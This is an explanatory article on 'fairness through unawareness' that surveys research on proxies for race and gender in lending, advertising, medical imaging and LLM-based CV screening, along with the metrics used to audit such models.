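# Fairness Through Unawareness: Should Sensitive Attributes Such as Race, Gender and Income Be in the Data?

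## What does it mean to leave a sensitive attribute out of a model?

Fairness through unawareness is the rule that a model is fair if its inputs exclude sensitive attributes. A sensitive attribute is a fact about a person, such as race, gender, religion or income, whose use in a decision is open to dispute. The rule applies to statistical models that help decide who gets a loan, a job, a university place or medical treatment. Its supporters reason that a model cannot discriminate by race if it never receives anyone's race. Critics reply that other variables carry much of the same information, and that an organisation that does not know its applicants' race cannot measure whether its model disadvantages some racial groups.

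Suppose a lender is designing an online application form that asks about income, savings, debts, job and address, and has to decide whether to ask about race too. Leaving the question out keeps applicants' race from the model and from anyone who might misuse or steal the records, but it also prevents the lender from counting how many Black and white applicants it turned down. Lenders in the United States largely don't get to choose. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that federal rules expect creditors to lend fairly without collecting or using an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex.

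### The rule stated exactly

The lender's model learns from old loans. For each past borrower, the lender has a row of inputs, such as income and savings, and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model should predict. Here the label is whether the borrower repaid. Training automatically searches for a formula that turns the inputs into scores that match the labels as closely as possible. The lender then enters a new applicant's details into the formula, gets a score such as "10% risk of default", and approves the applicant if the score is below a cut-off.

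Let A be the sensitive attribute, X all the other inputs, Y the outcome and Ŷ the model's prediction. An aware model computes Ŷ = f(X, A), while an unaware model leaves out A and computes Ŷ = f(X). *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives a formal definition of fairness through unawareness, under which any mapping from X to Y qualifies if it excludes A. The definition doesn't restrict what X contains or how f uses it, so a formula based on first names and postcodes satisfies it, as does one based on savings. A formula that happened to reject every Black applicant would also satisfy it, provided race was not an input.

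The definition also sets no conditions on where the labels come from. Loan repayment records are fairly reliable, but other labels are less so. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Arrests are higher where there are more police, and a resident with no arrest record may have broken the law without being caught. A model that leaves out race can still learn from labels that racial bias helped to produce.

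### Four separate decisions

People who argue about "leaving race out" often mean different things. The lender has to decide whether to collect the attribute, whether to train the model with it, whether to use it when predicting, and whether to use it in an audit, which compares the model's decisions or errors between groups.

| Name | Collect it? | Train with it? | Predict with it? | Audit with it? |
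|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware model, no data | No | No | No | No |
| Unaware model, unused data | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unaware model with an audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Disparate learning process | Yes | Yes | No | Optional |
| Group thresholds | Yes | Only to set the cut-offs | Yes | Optional |
| Aware model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Optional |

The term "disparate learning process" comes from *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017). In such a process, the algorithm can use race during training, for instance to penalise formulas that approve one group far more often than another. The finished formula takes only X, so the lender can use it without knowing a new applicant's race.

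Group thresholds instead use the attribute at the end, when a score is turned into a decision. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) start from a finished score, whatever went into it, and choose a cut-off for each group. To make a decision, the lender needs only the score and the applicant's group. The United States employment service adopted a similar method in 1981, when it began to rank candidates by percentile within their ethnic group, as Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned the practice.

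Every arrangement in the table except group thresholds and the aware model satisfies the formal definition of unawareness, because the prediction depends on X alone. So an objection to one unaware arrangement may not apply to another. For example, the objection that nobody can measure the remaining bias applies to a lender that never collected race, but not to one that collected race, kept it out of the model and audits the results. Privacy concerns apply to every lender that holds the data, even one that records race and never uses it.

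Wang and colleagues also distinguish deliberate omission from missing data. If an applicant skips the question on race, the lender knows as little as if the question had not been on the form, but nobody has adopted unawareness as a policy.

### What an audit measures

Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. The model scores each applicant as having either a 10% or a 60% risk of default, and the lender approves everyone scored at 10%. The figures below are invented, and they include whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which no real lender knows.

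| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| **Approved (score: 10% risk)** | 80 | 40 |
| would repay | 72 | 36 |
| would default | 8 | 4 |
| **Refused (score: 60% risk)** | 20 | 60 |
| would repay | 8 | 24 |
| would default | 12 | 36 |

The selection-rate gap is the difference between the groups in the share of people who get the favourable decision. Here it is 80% minus 40%, or 40 percentage points. Lipton and colleagues call this the Calders-Verwer gap, and researchers call a gap of zero "demographic parity". Some papers use the ratio of the two rates instead. Group 2's approval rate is 50% of Group 1's, well below the 80% that Hardt and colleagues mention as a rule of thumb in the legal literature.

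An error-rate gap is the difference between two groups in how often the lender makes a given mistake. Among people who would repay, the lender refuses 8 of 80 in Group 1 (10%) and 24 of 60 in Group 2 (40%), a gap of 30 points. Hardt and colleagues call the requirement that this gap be zero "equal opportunity", meaning that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in both groups. The lender also makes the opposite mistake, lending to people who will default, with 8 of 20 defaulters in Group 1 (40%) and 4 of 40 in Group 2 (10%). A stricter requirement, "equalized odds", requires both error rates to be the same in the two groups.

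A score is calibrated for a group if, among members given a risk of 10%, about 10% have the outcome. When this holds for every group, a score means the same thing for everyone. This model is perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the approved applicants in each group default and 60% of the refused would have. Models are often calibrated without any special correction. In their textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a standard model to predict income using census survey data from California, Texas and Florida, and its scores were close to calibrated for white, Black and Asian respondents. They add that this can only be expected if group membership is among the model's inputs or can be inferred from them.

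The invented lender therefore fully satisfies one measure but falls far short on the other two. This is because the groups have different base rates, the share of each group that has the outcome. In Group 1, 20% would default, compared with 40% in Group 2. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a calibrated score cannot in general also have equal error rates. Research on educational testing found the same kind of conflict. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that in 1971 Richard Darlington proved two leading definitions of a fair test incompatible unless the test predicted perfectly or the outcome had no correlation with group membership.

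These counts don't show whether the lender's model was aware or unaware, because unawareness is a condition on the inputs, while the gaps and calibration describe results. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Unawareness can be checked with a list of the model's inputs, but filling in the two columns of the table requires knowing each applicant's group.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

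United States discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, which is a sensitive attribute named in discrimination law. It covers a lender that openly uses race or deliberately picks a stand-in for it, as officials once did with literacy tests for voters. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification, and is roughly what European law calls indirect discrimination. It does not require intent, but unequal outcomes alone do not establish it.

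Computer scientists borrowed both terms and narrowed them. In many technical papers, "disparate treatment" means only that the model takes the attribute as an input, and "disparate impact" is another name for the selection-rate gap. For example, *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar and colleagues, 2016) describes its method as free of disparate treatment because the method does not use the sensitive attribute when making decisions. Lipton and colleagues prefer "treatment parity" and "impact parity" for the technical criteria, and warn that a method can meet both and still fail the legal and ethical standards that inspired them.

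### Why income is a different case

Most people would find it odd for a lender to ignore income. Borrowers repay loans out of income, so it is directly relevant to whether they repay, and *Classification* gives credit history and income as its first examples of what a loan model might use. Discrimination law also seldom protects income. The same chapter lists categories that United States law recognises, including race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth, but not income.

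Yet income varies with both race and gender. One of the textbook's examples is an imaginary start-up that predicts people's income from their DNA. It could probably beat random guessing, because DNA encodes ancestry and ancestry correlates with income in the United States. A later chapter, *A broader view of discrimination*, presents a case study of the pay gap between men and women who drive for Uber.

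A lender that drops income loses good evidence about repayment, but keeping it lets in some information about race and gender. Unawareness gives no guidance on this choice, because it applies only after someone has decided which attributes are sensitive. Kusner and colleagues take that decision as given in each problem. Whether income counts as sensitive can also depend on the setting. It is a routine input for a loan but far more contentious for a school place or a hospital bed, where ability to pay should not matter.

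### A rule named by its critics

Definitions of fairness that compare groups go back to work on educational and employment tests between 1966 and 1976. The modern computing literature began with data mining, the automatic extraction of rules from databases. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied rules for decisions such as credit approval and tested their approach on German credit records. They found that removing all the discriminatory attributes was not enough to prevent discrimination when other background knowledge was available.

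Calders and Verwer (2010), in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, studied the related problem of labels that record past biased decisions. They modified naive Bayes, a simple classifier, in three ways to make its decisions independent of the sensitive attribute. One version trained a separate model for each group and then balanced them. Another treated the unbiased label as hidden and tried to estimate it. All three methods require data on the sensitive attribute, which unawareness would leave out.

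The name "fairness through unawareness" reverses the title of *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). "Awareness" in that title refers to a measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand, not to giving a model people's race. Ideally the measure would be public, and a regulator or civil rights organisation might propose it. The paper's fairness condition is that similar people get similar chances: D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where d is the distance between two people and D the distance between their probabilities of each outcome. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The difficulty is agreeing on d, and Dwork and colleagues accept that comparing people from different groups may take human judgement.

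An appendix to the same paper, headed "Catalog of Evils", mentions "fairness through blindness", the idea of ignoring attributes such as sex or race, and explains how it fails. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues called the idea "fairness through unawareness" and judged it ineffective. Kusner and colleagues credited it with a "compelling simplicity" but noted that elements of X, the other features, can contain the same discriminatory information as A, the sensitive attributes.

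### Why the rule appeals

Part of the rule's practical appeal is that it is simple to check and document. The Stanford MSE 125 course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes "don't let the model see race" as the folk theory of fair machine learning. It calls this the easiest check to do, since it means reading a list of inputs, but the hardest to defend. The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* presents the rule as a working technique for hiring, credit scoring and diagnosis. Organisations can use it to show regulators which attributes a model leaves out, though the entry warns that correlated features may preserve the bias.

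The rule also matches what many people without technical training think of first. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people with no background in AI what would make a credit-rating model fair, and then asked them to turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. The model used 20 facts about each applicant from a German credit dataset. Nine of the participants wanted the lender to exclude certain features from training, and ten of the group's 47 criteria required this.

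Their lists did not match the law. One participant wanted to exclude gender, foreign-worker status and whether the applicant had a telephone. Another asked for decisions based on "my savings and salary", treating income as the fair alternative to gender.

Eight participants would have allowed some features in the model if they carried little or no weight. In a simple formula like the one in the study, giving gender a weight of zero also makes the prediction depend on X alone, though the other weights may differ if gender was present during training. Fourteen of the 18 participants wrote at least one criterion about outcomes, such as equal approval rates for men and women, and eight of those 14 also wrote criteria about which features the model may use.

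The study cannot establish how common these views are, because it asked only eighteen volunteers, recruited through a university's notices and social media, about a single scenario. The researchers had also explained legally protected features beforehand, which may have prompted participants to think about exclusion. However, the software had no option to exclude a feature, so participants who wanted this had to ask for it, and the researchers coded it by hand. One such participant asked about gender and foreign-worker status: "Wouldn't it just be fair to just not collect it at all?" The participant then allowed an exception for collecting the data after the fact for statistical purposes.

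## How can a model disadvantage a group it is never told about?

A model that never receives a sensitive attribute can still disadvantage a group if its other inputs carry information about who belongs to the group and that information helps predict the label. The information may come from one input or from many that each carry a little. Labels that record past discrimination make this information useful for prediction, so training can lead the model to use it.

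### One proxy

A proxy is a variable, or a combination of variables, that carries information about a sensitive attribute. The usual example is postcode, which predicts race well in a segregated city. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, found a less obvious one. They deleted gender from the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark with records on about 48,000 people. They then trained a decision tree, which sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and imagined a bank that lends to the predicted high earners.

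The tree's first question was about relationship status, and the possible answers in this dataset include "husband" and "wife". Far more men than women in the training data had high incomes, so a question that separates husbands from wives improves the predictions, and training puts it near the top. As a result, the bank sorts applicants partly by gender, although nobody gave it their gender.

### Many weak proxies

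A careful lender could have spotted "husband" and "wife" by reading the list of inputs, but that doesn't help when each input is only a weak clue to a person's group. Suppose 60% of Group 2 and 40% of Group 1 answer yes to some harmless question, such as whether they shop at a particular supermarket. Guessing a person's group from that answer is right 60% of the time. With 25 such questions, unrelated to one another within each group, guessing from the majority of the answers is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 questions it is right about 98% of the time.

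Inputs can also be informative only in combination. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of the language a person speaks at home, which reveals much more about whether they are an immigrant once the country they live in is known. Checking each input on its own would miss this. A page of text or a photograph holds many more clues than an application form.

If group membership helps to explain the labels, training shifts the weights on the other inputs to capture it, without needing a separate step to guess anyone's group.

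### Biased labels

Inferring group membership from proxies improves a model's predictions only when membership is related to the labels, as it is when the labels are biased against a group. When managers have underpaid women for years, any input that helps to tell women from men also helps to predict past pay. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, cites Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which learned from past hires who were mostly men.

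Some labels disadvantage a group even when the model doesn't infer who belongs to it, as when a health-care algorithm predicts what patients will cost instead of how ill they are. Labels can also be missing because of past bias. A lender only learns whether people default if it lends to them, so if it used to turn away good applicants from one group, its records don't show that those applicants would have repaid.

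Inputs can also be biased. Gillis distinguishes inputs that accurately record an unfair world from inputs that are inaccurate. For example, a woman's salary may be recorded accurately but still be lower because of discrimination at work.

### What happens to the other weights

Statisticians have long known what happens to a formula when someone leaves out a relevant variable that is correlated with the others. They call the result omitted-variable bias. Let s be the sensitive attribute, coded 0 for Group 1 and 1 for Group 2, and let x be one other input. Suppose the labels follow

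y = b1·x + b2·s

A regression of y on x alone, which fits the best straight line, gives x the weight cov(x, y)/var(x), the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Substituting the formula for y gives

cov(x, b1·x + b2·s)/var(x) = b1 + b2·cov(x, s)/var(x)

The first term is the weight x had when s was in the formula. The second term is the part of the effect of s that the weight on x now includes. It is zero only if s has no effect on the label or no correlation with x.

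Suppose an employer sets salaries by predicting pay from past records. Past pay, in thousands of dollars, was 2·education − 10·s, where s is 1 for Group 2 and 0 for Group 1. Each year of education added $2,000, and members of Group 2 were paid $10,000 less than members of Group 1 with the same education. The groups are equal in size. Education averages 14 years in Group 1 and 12 in Group 2, with a variance of 4 within each group.

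Across both groups, the variance of education is 5, which is 4 from within the groups plus 1 from the difference between their averages. The covariance of education and s is −0.5, which is negative because Group 2 has less education on average. When s is left out of the model, the weight on education becomes 2 + (−10)(−0.5)/5 = 3. The constant also adjusts so that average predicted pay still matches average past pay.

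| Model | Formula for predicted pay | Group 1 average | Group 2 average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 2·education − 10·s | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| Unaware | 3·education − 18 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Trained with s, then s set to 0 for everyone | 2·education | 28 | 24 | 4 |

Education accounts for 4 of the original gap of 14, and the penalty on Group 2 accounts for the other 10. Leaving out s removes most of the bias here, 8 of those 10, but the remaining 2 still affect Group 2 through an inflated weight on education.

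How much of the penalty survives depends on how well the remaining inputs predict the group. The surviving part is b2·R², where R² is the share of the variance in s that those inputs explain. Education explains 20% of it, so 2 of the 10 survive. Many weak proxies together can undo the benefit of leaving an attribute out. If the employer added inputs that did not themselves affect pay but raised R² to 90%, 9 of the 10 would survive and the gap would be 13, almost as large as the aware model's.

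The unaware model also changes who bears the penalty. A member of Group 1 with 10 years of education used to earn 20, but the unaware model predicts 12 because it treats little education as a sign of belonging to Group 2. For a member of Group 2 with 16 years of education, who used to earn 22, the model predicts 30.

### Train with the attribute, then mask it

The method in the last row of the table includes the sensitive attribute, s, in training so that other inputs don't stand in for it. The weight on education then stays at 2, because the weight on s captures the effect of s. When making decisions, the employer gives everyone the same value of s. Because the method uses s in training but not to tell people apart when making decisions, it is a disparate learning process.

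Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019) call this "train then mask" in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*. After fixing the attribute at one value, they search for the cut-off that gives the most accurate decisions. They build on work on omitted-variable bias by Žliobaitė and Custers (2016).

They illustrate the problem with eight invented college applicants. Two have the same test score and extracurricular record, but the college rejected the one from group A and admitted the one from group B. Group A still had a higher admission rate, three of four against two of four, because its members had higher test scores. If group membership is left out of the data, the trained model puts less weight on test scores relative to extracurricular activities, because high scores indicate membership of group A, which the college discriminated against. Simply equalising admission rates would make matters worse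 for group A by taking places from the applicants who had faced the discrimination. Train then mask keeps the weight that test scores have when group membership is included in training.

They compared the methods on three datasets, using a linear model. The table gives the selection-rate gap in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset and attribute | Aware | Attribute left out | Train then mask |
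|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, gender | 17.0 (82.5%) | 16.3 (82.4%) | 9.2 (82.3%) |
| German credit, age | 26 (75%) | 23 (73%) | 19 (74%) |
| COMPAS reoffending, race | 35 (76.8%) | 22 (76.5%) | 20 (76.6%) |

Leaving out gender barely changed the gap in the Adult data, where relationship status and other inputs still contained information about gender. Leaving out race in the COMPAS data, which cover 5,915 people, closed most of the gap that train then mask could close. The accuracy figures are almost identical, but even small differences matter in the Adult data because a model that predicted a low income for everyone would already score 75.6%.

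The method depends on an assumption that Ghili and colleagues call separability. The other inputs must combine into a single score in the same way for both groups, and the attribute can only shift the result. This assumption holds in the pay example, where a year of education is worth 2 to everyone. It fails if a year of education is worth 2 in one group and 1 in the other, because no single weight on education is right for both groups once the attribute is masked.

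Neural networks generally violate the assumption. Ghili and colleagues measured how often a model reversed the aware model's ranking of two members of the same group. They treat these reversals as a sign that the model is using proxies. On the German credit data, a neural network reversed 32.5% of pairs when they left age out and 26.4% when they trained it with age and then masked age. With the linear model, masking reduced the figure to zero.

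The method also rests on a judgement that the whole effect of s should be discarded. If members of Group 2 also had less work experience, and the employer had no record of experience, some of the 10 would reflect experience, and masking would discard that part too. Ghili and colleagues accept that their scores will not be calibrated. The method also leaves the remaining gap of 4 in place, even if Group 2 has less education because its schools were worse.

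In *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*, Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues (2023) used records of 158,629 births to build models of pregnancy complications that show each input's separate contribution to the risk. They suggest training a model with race and ethnicity included, then setting those contributions to zero before doctors use it. They did not test how this would change the predictions.

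### Facebook's two advertising tools

Most experiments on proxies use old public datasets, but a lawsuit let researchers study two versions of a working system, one with demographic inputs and one without.

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took a list of people from an advertiser and found other users who resembled them. In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued the company over housing discrimination in its advertising. Under the 2019 settlement, Facebook built a restricted version, Special Ad Audiences, for advertisements about housing, credit and jobs. It worked the same way but ignored users' gender, age, zip code, school, interests, relationship status, and political and religious views.

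Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared the two tools in *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”*. They drew seven lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records, ranging from no men to all men, and gave each list to both tools. They then paid to show the same plain advertisement for Google's search engine to every resulting audience, and used Facebook's reports to find the gender of the people it reached.

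With the all-male list, the advertisement's audience was over 99% men using the ordinary tool and over 95% using the restricted one. With the all-female list, it was at least 96% women using the ordinary tool and 91.2% using the restricted one. Audiences built from lists of one age group also resembled the list in age, though for voters aged 65 and over the restricted tool lowered the average age by up to six years.

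Facebook did not report race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which do. They built audiences from 10,000 Black voters, then uploaded separate lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters and checked how much Facebook's estimate of each audience's size dropped when they excluded each list. The drop showed how many people on the list were in the audience. The restricted tool's audience contained 62% of the active users on the Black list and 12% of those on the white list. The figures for the ordinary tool were 61% and 16%, so removing the inputs had, if anything, slightly increased the skew. These figures cover only voters whose race the researchers knew, and most people in each audience were not among them.

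A final test imitated an employer looking for people similar to its staff. The researchers used Facebook's own employees as the list, generating possible company email addresses that matched about 11,000 accounts. When they ran a generic job advertisement through the restricted tool, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of those reached, compared with 15% for the random list.

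These are large effects, but the tool is an unusually hard case for unawareness. Its task is to find people like those on a list, and when everyone on the list is a woman, that is close to predicting gender. Recovering gender would help a lender's model much less in predicting repayment. The employer test is nearer to ordinary use, but it covers one company. Some of the skew also arose later, when Facebook chose which members of an audience would see the advertisement. With the ordinary tool, even a half-male list led to the advertisement being shown to a group that was about 70% men. This step affected both tools, so it does not explain why their results were so similar. Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse Facebook of building the restricted tool badly or of breaking the settlement.

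### Mortgages

Lending is a better test of ordinary prediction, though lenders rarely publish their data. Gillis used a method she first developed with Jann Spiess to study real mortgage applications that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had collected. She simulated the defaults by fitting a model of which applications lenders had rejected and scaling its results to match published default rates. The simulated defaults may therefore contain some of the lenders' biases, and Gillis warns against reading her figures as observations of real borrowers.

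She trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on data from 2,000 borrowers, with more than 40 variables for each but not race. When she applied it to 2,000 other borrowers, it predicted lower risks for white applicants than for minority applicants. That alone doesn't prove the model had reconstructed race, because the groups also differ in income and debt.

She tested how much the inputs could reveal by using the rest of the data to predict two other protected attributes. She reports the results as an AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the attribute than to a random person without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. She reached 0.84 for whether a borrower was above the median age and 0.90 for marital status. Her variables were mostly the traditional ones that mortgage lenders use, so she expects that lenders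 with data on shopping or social media could predict these attributes more accurately. These results show that the inputs contained information about age and marital status, but they don't show that a model predicting default would use it.

In Gillis's account, whether a model would use a sensitive attribute depends on why the attribute is predictive. Race may predict default only because it correlates with wealth, which the lender has not measured. Better data on wealth would then make race and its proxies less useful for prediction. Age, by contrast, may directly affect a borrower's future income. More data then make age easier to reconstruct without making it any less useful, until the aware and unaware models give nearly the same predictions.

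Besides using proxies, a new model can widen a gap by spreading its predictions further apart, which can turn small differences between borrowers into larger differences in price. Gillis compared a simple regression on four variables with a random forest that used everything except race, and found that the forest's predictions were more spread out. Her comparison changed both the number of inputs and the type of model, so either change, or both, could explain the wider spread.

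*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and Walther, 2022), a study of United States mortgages, separates two ways a machine learning model may widen gaps between groups. The model may infer race from other inputs, which the paper calls triangulation, or it may capture the relationship between permitted inputs and default more closely than older models did, which the paper calls flexibility. The study finds that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning, and it attributes the wider gaps in interest rates mainly to flexibility.

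Suppose the risk of default rises steeply below a certain income. A straight-line model underestimates this rise and undercharges the poorest borrowers, while a flexible model captures it and charges them more. If one group has a larger share of poor borrowers, switching to the flexible model raises the group's average price. Searching for proxies would not change this, because the model uses income only to predict default, not to guess anyone's race.

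### What counts as proxy discrimination?

Nearly everyone who writes about proxy discrimination condemns it, but they disagree on how to define it. Tschantz compares definitions based on association, causation and intent.

Under the simplest definitions, an input is a proxy for race if it correlates with race. These definitions are too broad, because almost every input correlates with race at least weakly. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle cell allele. The result correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle cell anaemia is plainly using it because of its link to the disease.

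Datta and colleagues also require causation. They look inside the model for an intermediate calculation that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also changes the final decision. The calculation and the attribute must each predict the other. They measure influence by replacing one person's intermediate result with another's and counting how often the decision changes.

In their hypothetical example, a bank lends to people in white neighbourhoods who are keen to borrow, and to people in Black neighbourhoods who are not keen and will probably turn the offer down. If half the people in each place are keen, the approval rates are equal, and an audit comparing them would find no gap. The model still uses neighbourhood to treat Black and white applicants in opposite ways. Detecting this requires access to the model's formula and to data on race.

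Even then, Datta and colleagues leave people to judge whether a model's use of a feature linked to a sensitive attribute is acceptable. They expect that people would reject the use of "husband" and "wife" in a loan model. In a second dataset of Japanese credit applications, a decision tree trained without gender relied on whether the applicant had a job. Joblessness was somewhat associated with gender, but they suggest that a lender could defend using it as relevant to repayment.

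In another causal test, based on omitted-variable bias, an auditor trains the model with and without the sensitive attribute and compares the weight on the suspected proxy. In the pay example, education's weight falls from 3 to 2 when s is added, so a third of the original weight reflected group membership. Tschantz notes that the test is unreliable when two inputs are equally good predictors, since some training methods split the weight between them and others may drop either one.

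A third family of definitions depends on intent, or on why the proxy is useful. A lender that picks postcodes to avoid Black applicants is discriminating by proxy on any view. Automated training may select the same postcodes without that intent, because race helps to predict the label. Tschantz reports that the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz count both cases as proxy discrimination, since in both the postcode is useful because it tracks race. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* proposes a statistical test, drawn from employment law, for whether an input systematically penalises members of a protected group.

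Facebook's restricted tool meets the first definition, since its audiences were strongly associated with gender. Nobody outside the company could apply Datta and colleagues' definition, because Facebook did not disclose the tool's exact inputs or formula. There is also no evidence of intent. Tschantz concludes that no single definition is clearly correct and that the term covers several related worries. He doubts that a ban on proxy discrimination as such could work, because a narrow definition would miss much of what people object to and a broad one would rule out almost all classification.

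## Can a model that reads text or images be kept unaware?

A lender can remove race from a table of applicants by deleting a column, but a CV, a conversation or a chest X-ray has no such column. An employer can black out the name on a CV, but the applicant's school, hobbies, languages and phrasing may still point to their race or gender. In a scan, the clues may be spread over thousands of pixels. These clues are proxies, like those in tables, but nobody has listed them. The formal definition of unawareness is hard even to apply here, because a page of prose isn't divided into attributes.

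### Race in medical scans

Radiologists widely believe that they can't tell a patient's race from a scan. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from the images alone. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Guessing would score 0.5. The chest X-ray and CT models also worked on datasets they had not been trained on.

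Gichoya and colleagues found no obvious explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body size reached only 0.65. When they reduced the images to 160 by 160 pixels, the models' AUC stayed above 0.95, and the models still beat guessing at 4 by 4. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. Models still predicted race well when trained on images filtered to keep only fine texture, which the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize as X-rays. The researchers concluded that a "colorblind" model could be impossible in medical imaging.

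These networks were trained on race labels, unlike ordinary diagnostic models. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, included a test closer to practice. The team trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and trained only a new final layer to predict race from the network's internal features. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. A disease model's features can therefore contain information about race, although this doesn't show that the model's diagnoses depend on that information.

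The result may not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos but did much worse on race, especially at other institutions. Its experiments suggest that the models predicted race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

### Dialect

In text, the way a person writes can be enough to signal their race to a model. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translated them into standard American English, so that one version might begin "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". They gave the tweets to 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and measured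 what the models predicted about the writer. No prompt mentioned race. Results were similar for unpaired tweets in each dialect.

The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they favoured conviction 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they favoured the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

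GPT-4's strongest associations included "intelligent" and "brilliant" when the prompts named African Americans, but "suspicious" and "aggressive" when they used the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The newer model's associations with the named group were much more favourable, but those with the dialect had not clearly improved. All these models are now several generations old, and no court would decide a case on one tweet, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. They do show that a model can treat a group well when a prompt names it and badly when only the style of writing reveals it, so removing names would not have helped.

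### CVs without names

Some public employers already remove names, gender and nationality from CVs before anyone reads them. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether that is enough for 18 language models. They generated 100 nameless CVs for real job advertisements in Singapore, then added a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They varied this section to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman, and kept the rest of the CV the same.

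When asked, the models identified ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. In the detailed test, which covered only Gemini 3 Flash, languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, while activities and hobbies were the main clues to gender. The models also favoured some groups. They compared each version with the same CV without the added section, and the win rates of the best- and worst-placed groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Chinese men usually came first, and Indian candidates did worst. Asking for a short explanation before the verdict did not reliably narrow the gap.

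Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical details on purpose, such as volunteering at a mosque, so the gaps reflect strong cues rather than typical CVs. An employer might also reasonably value some of the details, such as belonging to a robotics club.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested whether models can still infer ethnic background from a CV if the employer removes languages too. They wrote 620 CV versions for jobs in Sydney, all with English as the only language listed and with clues to ethnic background that ranged from explicit to faint. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, identified the intended group 76% of the time overall. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but their success ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faintest.

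Yet the hints hardly affected the models' assessments. On a 100-point suitability scale, any common difference between minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points. Most models shortlisted everyone, so the shortlists provided little evidence for or against bias. Chen and Xiao also found that the form of the question could create an apparent bias. When the models had to choose between two CVs, they mostly picked the first, and some groups seemed to be severely disadvantaged. When the models could declare a tie, most did so at least 94% of the time.

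Both studies found that ethnicity could be recovered from CVs without names, but only Tan and colleagues found substantial effects on decisions. Language may partly explain the difference. When they varied only the stated language, the version suggesting a Chinese candidate won most often in all four models they tested.

### Swapping the names

Researchers more often swap the names and keep everything else identical. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with distinctively white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. An earlier field experiment had found a gap of 1.6 points at large American companies. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5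 Turbo also favoured men, while most newer models favoured women, one by 5.8 points. The evidence for a reversal is limited because GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only older model tested.

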